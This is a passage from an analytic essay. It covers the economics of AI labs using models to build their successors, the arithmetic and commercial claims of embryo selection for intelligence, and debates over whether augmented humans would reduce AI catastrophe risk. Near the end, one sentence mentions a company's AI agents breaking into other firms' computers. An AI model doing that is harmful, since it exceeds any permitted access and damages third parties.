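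What we know about private use inside the laboratories comes mostly from their own claims, many of which appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share must have started at 1% or less.

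Lines of code are a bad measure of progress, as the GitHub results show, and the share of code that AI writes can also mislead. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the data page for a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The fourfold figure is a better measure in principle, but it is the researchers' opinion of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

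### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory stopped adding researchers and computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress accelerates by itself if

R × E × C > 1

where R is the return to research, E is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and C is the number of points that better algorithms add.

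To estimate R, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a model needs to reach a given ability) by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so R is about 1. They estimate C from the relationship between computing power and scores, which gives about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The condition then requires E to be at least 1/6.5, so a new model that scored one point higher would have to raise the laboratory's research productivity by at least about 15%.

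The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. With E at 9%, the product is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which in Yudkowsky's terms means k is still below 1.

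This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure roughly doubles R and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9%. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive. A doubling over 16 points is about 4% a point, too little under either efficiency estimate. The gain from the most recent models may also be much larger than the average since early 2025.

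Several things could weaken the loop as it speeds up. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so having more ideas helps less if the number of computers doesn't grow too. The easy improvements may run out. AI might also become excellent at tasks with a quick, definite check, such as making a program run faster, while remaining poor at choosing which problem to work on. A laboratory could then see rapid progress on its own benchmarks while hospitals and law firms benefit much less.

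Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress.

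### Who pays for the next model

People who ask for recipes and workout plans do almost no next-stage work, but their subscriptions help pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better models bring in more revenue, and companies use it to buy more computers and data for building better models still. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some companies. For these customers, as for gamers who buy graphics cards, the next stage is a by-product.

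AI laboratories get most of their money from investors, so ordinary customers matter partly because they persuade investors that many more people will pay later. Relying on investors makes the laboratories vulnerable in a way that the chip industry mostly was not by the 1970s. If investors lost confidence, laboratories might have to cut research even while their engineers were eager to continue and the tools were still improving, as Engelbart's laboratory had to.

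Users keep a large part of the benefit of AI assistants, so it does not help the laboratories buy computers. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans gained at least $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. Users can contribute to AI development without paying, because OpenAI may train its models on the messages of people who have not opted out.

People who neither work in the chain nor pay for it can also delay it. Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Such opposition is active prevention in Chalmers's sense only if the opponents want to stop AI, but people who just don't want a huge building nearby can have the same effect.

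### When the system does the work itself

An assistant that finds a mistake in an engineer's reasoning amplifies the engineer, while an agent that takes one instruction and returns a finished program has done most of the thinking itself. Many uses of AI fall between these two, and people are moving toward the second. When people produce a blog post or an article with Claude's chat product or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human request in Claude Code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study, and people approved roughly half of all pull requests without writing a comment.

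A useful test of whether an AI assistant is amplifying its user is how much worse the result would be if the person contributed nothing after the first instruction. By that test, software development was still largely human amplification in the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, because human judgement limited developers' output. By contrast, a reviewer who approves code without reading it may be accountable for the code, but she is not solving a problem.

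Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, by itself and at the same cost. An AI laboratory that reached this point might keep employing people because of regulation or habit, but it would no longer need their skills to build the next model. Its models could still make everyone else better at solving problems, so human amplification could continue after augmented people had stopped driving it.

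An engineer who leaves for a bank can delay the next brain implant, because her employer has to find and train a replacement. If AI systems do the research, her departure hardly matters, and the reinvestment share depends instead on how managers divide the company's computers between building the next model and serving customers.

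## Embryo selection and gene editing

An AI laboratory can use a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends, but a child born from a selected embryo needs about 25 years before they can do research. Parents have paid for this kind of selection since about 2020. The expected gain per child is still small, and the parents mostly want a healthy child who does well in life.

### From a genetic score to a chosen embryo

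Thousands of DNA variants are each very slightly associated with intelligence. Researchers estimate these associations by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person or embryo carries, weighted by those estimates. For embryo selection, doctors use IVF to fertilise several eggs in a laboratory, then take a few cells from each embryo. A company reads the DNA and scores the embryos, and the parents choose which one to implant, without any change to its DNA.

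The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is:

gain = (expected best of n draws) × (spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the score)

The first factor is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of genetic potential among one couple's embryos. IQ has a variance of 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that, and half of the genetic variance is between siblings, the variance among embryos is about 56 and the spread is 7.5 points. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and an embryo's true genetic potential. With ten embryos, a perfect score would give a gain of 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or 11.6 IQ points, and an accuracy of 0.3 would give 3.5.

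*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that, if prediction were perfectly accurate, selecting the better of two embryos would gain 4.2 IQ points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3. The table below adds two lower accuracies and a row for five embryos, roughly the number a typical IVF cycle yields.

| Embryos | Expected best (standard deviations) | Accuracy 1 | Accuracy 0.62 | Accuracy 0.3 |
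|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

Doubling the accuracy of the genetic score doubles the gain, but it takes about a hundred times as many embryos to get the same increase. Some of the gain is also lost when the best embryo doesn't survive freezing or fails to implant. Gwern Branwen's analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 would add about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for real IVF patients after such losses. Branwen expects that simple selection will never add more than about 7.5 points.

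### Claims of seven points

A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated that embryo selection would raise IQ by an average of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, which corresponds to an accuracy of a little under 0.3. The researchers also tested a height score on 28 large families with grown-up children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The families had about ten children each, so guessing would have found the tallest child in about three. The score did better than chance, but not well enough to promise any particular couple a tall child.

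Companies now claim much larger gains in intelligence. On 18 September 2026 the New York firm Nucleus Genomics announced a score and said that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that parents who choose the top embryo over an average one get only half of that, about 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos. A rival, Herasight, claims six to nine points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog survey of the companies. Herasight has also called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable.

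Nucleus's figure implies an accuracy of about 0.62 in the formula. The company reports that its score explains 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, a correlation of 0.44. The two numbers are compatible because 0.44 is the correlation with siblings' eventual ability, which also varies for non-genetic reasons. That ability has a spread of about 10.7 points instead of 7.5, and 1.54 × 10.7 × 0.44 gives the same 7 points.

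Even if Nucleus is right about the average, most of the difference between siblings remains unpredictable. By its own figures, roughly one in four selected children would fall below the level expected of an average embryo from the same parents. Shai Carmi, who led the 2019 study, made the same point about smaller gains, telling Medical Xpress (2019) that a higher predicted IQ does not guarantee a higher actual one.

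The average is also open to doubt. Nucleus's "IQ" is based on a short verbal and numerical quiz taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health database, and the company adjusted its results upwards because such a quiz is unreliable. The siblings were all of European ancestry, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that the scores work less well for people of other ancestries.

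A score can also look accurate because it partly identifies advantaged families. If a variant is common among families who live near good schools, it will predict test results without affecting anyone's brain. That doesn't help parents choose between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes how researchers can separate these family effects from the direct effects of genes by comparing siblings, whose genetic differences are almost random. The study behind it, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, found that family effects were largest for cognitive and educational traits.

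The geneticist Sasha Gusev made this objection in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. One of his simulations assumes that genes account for only 14% of the variation in a trait once family effects are removed. If that were true of intelligence, the spread among embryos would be about 4 IQ points, and using a perfect polygenic score to choose the best of ten embryos would gain only 6 points. Nucleus claims a larger gain for its imperfect score.

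The companies do test their scores on siblings. Herasight's preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that its score explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people and improves on earlier scores in 4,642 pairs of siblings. Scores have improved since 2019, so selecting among ten embryos probably gains more than 3 IQ points, but the estimate of 7 relies mainly on tests by companies that sell the product.

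In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. The following September, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can identify which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

### Editing and breeding in the laboratory

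Selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child and its descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Although he targeted only one gene, the edits were uneven and did not reproduce the protective variant he was trying to copy.

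Raising intelligence through gene editing would require hundreds of edits. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes paired with IQ scores, could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. That assumes researchers can tell which variants cause the difference, which is hard because a genetic score can predict IQ from variants that have no effect themselves but sit near the ones that do. It also assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond any combination found in nature, and that a laboratory can make all the edits without damaging the cell. Nobody has come close to doing this in a human embryo that went on to become a child.

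Laboratories might also be able to make eggs by turning a skin or blood cell into a stem cell, which can become many types of cell, and then into an egg. Japanese researchers have produced healthy mice this way, but nobody has produced a human baby. With hundreds of eggs, a couple could choose from far more embryos, which *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates might add 15 to 30 IQ points. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the hardest problem for this and other powerful genetic methods is giving the cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell with the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child, even if its DNA is perfect.

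Sperm and eggs from stem cells would also make iterated embryo selection possible. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes the four steps that Shulman and Bostrom proposed:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make more embryos.
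4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Embryo selection could be repeated over several rounds without waiting for anyone to grow up in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos each round could add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, if the genetic score used to choose them were perfect. At six months a round, ten rounds would take five years, compared with 250 years for ten human generations. These estimates are much less secure than those for a single round. A score derived from ordinary people may be inaccurate for embryos with combinations of genetic variants that nobody has ever had, and an IQ of 230 has no clear meaning because there is no group of people against which to define it.

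The philosopher Sparrow (2013) called the same procedure "in vitro eugenics". It would weaken the genetic tie that most parents want with their children. The laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children might be more closely related to one another than to the people raising them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough guess that the first optimised embryos could cost $1 million to $100 million, far too much to repeat for every couple.

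### A chain that waits for childhood

If each genetically enhanced generation takes 25 years to start research, three generations take about 75 years, plus the time they spend on research. *Biointelligence Explosion* predicts that genetic gains will accumulate over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

The delay also weakens the recursive loop. The first child from polygenic selection was born in 2020 and will be 25 in 2045. Ordinary geneticists will have spent those years improving the scores and perhaps learning to make human eggs, so the next method may already be on sale when the first selected adults enter a laboratory. There were probably a few hundred children selected this way in 2025. If there are now 500 and they choose careers like the mathematically gifted Americans described earlier, between zero and about fifty of them will work on the next stage of amplification, and their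 average gain from selection will be a few IQ points.

Iterated embryo selection avoids most of the wait for each generation to grow up. Each round improves the embryos genetically, but embryos cannot improve the method, so the biologists carrying out the tenth round are no more intelligent than they were in the first. The rounds together therefore amount to one large stage of amplification. The people born from it can decide whether to pursue another only once they grow up. By then, the laboratory may have used up most of the known helpful variants, so the next stage might need a new idea rather than more rounds.

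### Companies and their customers

Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus has raised about $32 million from backers including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Alexis Ohanian's Seven Seven Six. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ. Orchid and Genomic Prediction focus on disease. Sam Altman has backed Conception, which is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. He has also invested in Preventive, which announced $30 million in 2025 to study whether editing embryos to prevent inherited disease can be safe.

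The customers are few and mostly rich. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes them as mainly Silicon Valley executives, investors and entrepreneurs, and puts the price of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. But a woman interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* had spent about $10,000 on Nucleus's screening after 18 months of trying to conceive. She wanted the best chance of a healthy baby and found the other predictions merely interesting.

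Jonathan Anomaly, who works for Herasight, likewise says in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* (Warne and Anomaly) that most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. He has an interest in making the business sound moderate, and parents may prefer to give a reporter a medical reason. But a couple with five embryos and a family history of breast cancer do have to weigh cancer risk against predicted IQ, and each additional trait they select for reduces the expected gain in intelligence.

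Salespeople appeal to other motives. Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, suggested that people would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. Because MIT has limited places, that gain would come largely at the expense of other applicants.

In a survey of American adults that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, 38% said they were more likely than not to use polygenic screening if it slightly raised their child's chance of attending a top-100 college. On the same condition, 28% said so of gene editing and 68% of a test-preparation course. They were answering a hypothetical question about free and safe services, so far fewer would probably go through IVF to get this advantage. In older surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, 13% to 28% of respondents approved of selecting embryos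 for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose sharply.

As with graphics cards, buyers can fund the next stage without caring about it. A company can score embryos for diabetes and intelligence using the same laboratory and much of the same software, so parents worried about disease help fund both. Eggs made from stem cells have an even larger market among infertile couples. If iterated selection ever becomes possible, it will probably be a by-product of treating infertility.

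### What the law allows

The rules differ much more on selection than on editing.

| Country | Choosing an embryo for predicted intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban | Congress bars the FDA from considering applications |
| United Kingdom | Illegal; clinics may test only for approved serious conditions | Illegal |
| Germany | Illegal; testing only for serious inherited disease or likely miscarriage or stillbirth | A crime |
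| China | Clinics may test only for medical reasons | A crime since 2021 |
| India | Illegal; testing only for listed disorders | National research guidelines forbid it |

Bans on selection are hard to enforce because the product is information. *Nucleus Genomics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the company limits its services in Britain and India. But some British patients have had a permitted test for chromosome problems, asked their clinic for the raw data, and sent it to an American company for an IQ prediction. Editing is easier to police because someone has to alter the embryo and implant it. Even so, He Jiankui edited embryos without his government's approval and spent three years in prison.

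### The plan to solve AI safety, and the objection that AGI comes first

tsvibt's organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, promotes these technologies for an unusual reason. tsvibt believes that AGI will destroy humanity's future unless people can solve philosophical problems that are beyond anyone now alive, which is why the target is as high as seven standard deviations. The idea has a history in AI safety. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the dangers of AI, already presented iterated selection as one of very few methods that might make people intelligent enough to improve the odds of safe AI.

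Parents want something much more modest than the Berkeley plan requires. A couple may be delighted with a healthy child who is a few points cleverer than expected, and they want the child to be theirs. The plan needs a gain about fifteen times larger than the one Nucleus advertises, and it would still work if the children were hardly related to the people raising them. *New cause area*, a March 2026 forum post by tsvibt, proposes a "motivational firewall" between the parents' aims and the project's. The project would offer parents a choice and leave the decision to them, so that nobody could use the good of humanity to justify pressing anyone to have a particular kind of child.

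Many of the critical replies to the post are about eugenics and discrimination, but one commenter objects that the children would not be active researchers for 20 to 25 years, while AGI might come within 15. The commenter would rather work on safe AI directly, then use it to develop human enhancement faster and with less risk.

tsvibt concedes that the genetic route is almost useless if AGI arrives that soon, but thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that it will come within 15 years. tsvibt also hopes for a pause in AI development, and argues that a pause achieves little unless people use it to become better at solving the problem. Even a modest chance of a long wait is then valuable. If genetic methods could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, that would help in every case where AGI would have arrived during those ten years.

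This benefit depends heavily on the yearly chance that AGI arrives. If that chance is 5% in every year that AGI has not yet arrived, the probability that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. At 10% a year, which is close to tsvibt's limit of 80% within 15 years, the probability falls to 1%. At 20% it is about one in ten thousand. These probabilities measure the benefit only if the augmented people would make the world safe, which is a separate dispute.

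The reply is reasonable for someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away. It should be much less persuasive to someone who accepts Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028, because a child conceived this year would still be a toddler then.

A recursive chain requires several strong stages, but tsvibt's argument requires only one. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 28% chance that one 25-year childhood finishes first, but only a 2% chance that three in a row (75 years) do. Even at 1% a year, three childhoods would finish before AGI less than half the time.

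### Whose purpose is it?

If the Berkeley Genomics Project succeeds, the first children will eventually turn 18. The people who worked to bring them into existence wanted their help with AI safety, but the children never agreed to provide it.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that choosing a child's genes is different from trying to shape her aims through piano lessons, religion or talk about the family firm. A child can argue with her parents' expectations as she grows up and eventually reject them, but she cannot argue with a decision made before her birth, so she may not feel like the sole author of her own life. Another philosopher, Joel Feinberg, argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults violate when they close off choices the child should make later.

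Greater intelligence passes Feinberg's test better than most traits do, because it would help a violinist, a farmer or a physicist and so opens more careers than it closes. Habermas's objection is stronger against assigning children a purpose than against choosing their genes. A mother can choose an embryo for its score without telling the child how to use the intelligence, whereas a founder who announces that these children exist to save the world is telling them what their lives are for. It seems fair to explain the problem to them and offer them a job, but unfair to treat refusal as breaking an obligation.

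Founders of an embryo selection or gene editing program could not legally force the people born through it to do research. A contract signed before someone's birth could not bind them as an adult, and courts generally will not make even a person who signed a contract willingly perform a job she no longer wants. Parents lose legal authority when a child comes of age. They could still attach conditions to an inheritance, but a person of extraordinary ability would have plenty of other ways to earn a living.

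Choosing genes gives the founders no better control over what the children will care about. A commenter on *New cause area* suggests subsidising cognitive improvement only for parents who also accept a moral improvement, such as greater empathy. But genetic scores predict personality much less well than intelligence, and no score can predict whether someone will care about AI safety in 2050. A very kind child might become a nurse instead of working on AI safety. A more intelligent child might also use the reasoning ability the founders hoped to create to find a mistake in their argument.

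The same comment thread contains a broader version of this worry, that tsvibt "[isn't] in charge of society" and would have little say in how others used the technology. Governments and employers would make their own offers to the same young adults. On motive, tsvibt mainly argues that if the method is cheap and widely available, some of the people it produces will happen to be both able and eager to work on the problem. If there were 10,000 such people and only one in a hundred were interested, a founder could still hire a hundred.

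## Would smarter people make catastrophe more or less likely?

If a founder hired 100 of 10,000 augmented people to work on AI safety, the other 9,900 would be free to do something else, and a few of them might do something terrible. Philosophers began arguing about this danger in 2008, mostly thinking of drugs, genes and weapons. tsvibt and others who fear AGI have since had a similar argument about whether augmented people would prevent a disaster or bring it closer.

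### The case for improving morals too

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu opened the debate with a paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people's thinking. Their argument has five steps, which the philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes in order to attack them:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
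2. As science advances, ever smaller groups can harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
3. A huge population is bound to include a few people who want to do this, unless people in general become much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals by that much, or is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement exists.

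A hypothetical example shows how steps 2 and 3 work together. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a vast scale if they knew how. If 1,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.1%. If a million people know how, the chance is about 63%, even though the share of people willing to do it is the same.

Persson and Savulescu think human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools and has not caught up with modern technology. They want to use biology to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they argued that a safe and effective way of doing so should be compulsory.

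Harris calls the first step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where a gunman killed 32 people within minutes, and claimed that people can almost never save 32 lives that quickly. Harris responds with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 stopped a man from setting off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people. Harris adds that vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions.

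Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such rescues depend on rare opportunities. Any driver could kill people today by driving into a crowd, but most will never have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox and had to reach every country, while terrorists could start an epidemic by releasing the virus at major airports. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses if anyone removes a single card.

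Those who expect smarter people to make catastrophe more likely have the stronger argument about individuals acting alone. But far more people work to prevent mass murder than to commit it, and augmentation would also help defenders such as police officers and vaccine researchers. The first step of the argument leaves open whether the defenders would keep up with the attackers.

Harris also doubts that wickedness is the main problem. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its village idiots, one of whom might cause a disaster through incompetence. Better thinking might prevent such a disaster where better motives would not. Persson and Savulescu accept the danger but point out that they had called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient.

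The two sides disagree more deeply about whether thinking better makes people behave better. Harris argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education and clearer reasoning can correct. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often know what is right and still fail to do it, and that hatred that seemed to have faded can return, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Harris also thinks people behave badly because they have many purposes and are seldom thinking about being good. That fits Richard Feynman, who was intelligent and, as far as anyone can tell, had decent motives, but did not reconsider his work on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat.

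### The cost of waiting

Biological moral enhancement would need much new science. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton (2010) therefore argues that it is contradictory to want moral enhancement urgently while worrying about faster science, since cleverer researchers would probably discover how to enhance morality sooner. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that opposing cognitive enhancement threatens the development of moral enhancement.

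Delaying intelligence amplification is dangerous too. Harris points to everyone who dies of a disease that faster research would have cured. Fenton points to climate change, which might threaten human survival if nobody finds better technology in time, though dealing with it seems to need political agreement at least as much as cleverer engineers.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever proposed holding back cognitive enhancement. They had said progress was for the worse in one respect, not overall, and they ask why society cannot pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at once. This removes much of the practical disagreement. In later work they go further and speculate that technological progress has been bad on balance ever since it gave people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

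Embryo selection may not be able to raise intelligence and altruism together, because parents can already buy a few expected IQ points but nobody sells a comparable gain in altruism. If intelligence comes first simply because it is easier to measure, Persson and Savulescu's worry applies even if everyone agrees with them.

### An elite, or more colleagues?

A small group of amplified people might be dangerous even if none of them were murderers. Vinge reports the warning about a sinister elite and says it troubled him because millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, even though the losers in a modern economy can usually copy the winners or work for them. He thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one, which is a reason to doubt that the human path is safer than AI.

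Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, is more optimistic. He expects that genetically engineered people would eventually become smarter and more persuasive than everyone else, but would largely work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them. He uses these people as an analogy for AI systems, which he thinks would also seek legal rights, take jobs and trade, because trade can leave both sides better off.

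Most very able people become academics, doctors, lawyers or managers, which supports Barnett so far. But these people have many equals and need their employers. A group with abilities that nobody else had might gain more by taking power than by earning a salary. Respect for institutions also gives little protection against catastrophe, since the physicists who built nuclear weapons worked for their governments.

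### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 as a check for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. When someone claims that raising a quantity would be harmful, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be harmful too. Anyone who answers yes to both is claiming that the present level is about the best available, and should explain why.

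Intelligence was Bostrom and Ord's main example. In one of their thought experiments, a poison in the water supply will cause everyone slight brain damage, so people develop a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before. Hardly anyone would want to keep poisoning the water to prevent that, so it is hard to see why the same gain would be bad if people sought it deliberately.

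tsvibt applies the test to the risk of AGI in three lines. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk. tsvibt adds that this is not really a proof.

The first argument is the weakest. A less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build AGI, and chimpanzees will never build it. The danger might rise with intelligence until people can build AGI, and fall only once they can also control it. If the danger is still rising, a small gain in intelligence would increase it, even though a very large gain would reduce it.

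tsvibt's second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects arguments against amplification, not all of which tsvibt believes. One of them answers the reversal test directly. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could leave a society less able to control dangerous technology. The present level would then be better than its neighbours because everything else fits it. This is a stronger objection to an implant that spreads within a few years than to genetic selection, which would give institutions decades to adapt.

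### Ideas, abundance and access

tsvibt agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harm is easier than help, yet draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient takes years of learning. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is much easier than getting useful power from it. If harm needs few ideas and help needs many, more intelligence should do more for the people trying to help. The difference is greatest for problems that allow only one attempt, such as building the first AGI, because nobody can learn from failure and the theory has to be right beforehand.

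A bell curve gives this some support. Suppose, crudely, that building a terrible weapon takes an IQ of 130 and inventing a defence takes 160, and that everyone in a country of 100 million gains 10 points.

| Group | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ above 130 (could build the weapon) | 2.3 million | 9.1 million | 4-fold |
| IQ above 160 (could invent the defence) | 3,200 | 43,000 | 13-fold |

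The potential defenders multiply three times as fast. But Persson and Savulescu could reply that one attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and there are now four times as many potential attackers. The outcome depends on whether a defence, once invented, works against every attacker, as a good vaccine might, or whether defenders have to stop each attack separately.

tsvibt also argues that intelligence would weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies promise that AGI will cure diseases, make energy cheap and produce films, and millions of geniuses could do all this without it. A richer society could also spend more on watching AI developers, and might treat gifted children better. tsvibt suspects that miserable schooldays push some of them towards AI research, but doesn't know whether this applies to 4% of them or 40%.

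Companies have other reasons to want AGI, which weakens this argument. Software is cheap to copy and cannot resign, so companies would still want AGI even if they could hire many geniuses. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also suggests that AI developers might hurry if they expected augmented people to replace or stop them.

Who has access to amplification matters a great deal in both essays. If only a few people can get a method, tsvibt writes, a group with unusual morals might capture it and escape everyone else's control, or the people who have it might drift away from ordinary morality. If everyone can get it, the majority can better restrain such groups. tsvibt assumes open access partly because keeping the method from others would be wrong and would cause justified conflict, and partly because companies already sell embryo screening to parents.

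Open access could take a long time to arrive. Embryo screening is still expensive and does nothing for adults. The first strongly augmented people would therefore grow up among voters, judges and police officers who had not been augmented, so the majority would be no better at restraining them for a generation or more.

### Where AI research would get its talent

*HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes two kinds of AI development. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, using huge data centres. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and may need only a few people with ordinary computers. Blue research is held back more by the difficulty of finding ideas, so smarter people would speed it up more, and governments would find it hard to detect. Red research is easier to regulate, but it attracts people by offering money and status. It has grown rapidly despite public warnings, so augmented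 children who hear the same warnings may also take jobs in it.

The essay gives several reasons why AI development would make better use of the extra talent than safety research would. Developers can run many experiments at once, and a new training method often combines with other people's improvements. Safety researchers cannot yet experiment on AGI, and they often make progress by finding out why a class of solutions must fail. Each researcher has to understand those failures before contributing, so the work is hard to divide among many people. Safety research may also depend more on patience and humility, which amplification might leave unchanged. It would then benefit mainly from a few extremely clever people, while AI development could also use thousands who were somewhat cleverer.

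Amplifying human intelligence might not help even if it sped up AGI and safety research equally. If AGI needs 20 more years of work and making it safe needs 40, doubling the speed of both would bring AGI in 10 years and safety in 20.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that very able people find a much shorter route to safety, which is what tsvibt hopes for. It also depends on safety work staying separate from product development. A company whose AI agents break into other firms' computers has a commercial reason to pay for at least some safety research, though perhaps not for the philosophical work tsvibt considers most important.

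Intelligence amplification would help regulators less than researchers. Passing a law takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to get used to an idea, and most of the people involved would be adults whom genetic methods cannot help. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns of a threshold beyond which AI researchers can evade the rules, as people evade taxes or copy films.

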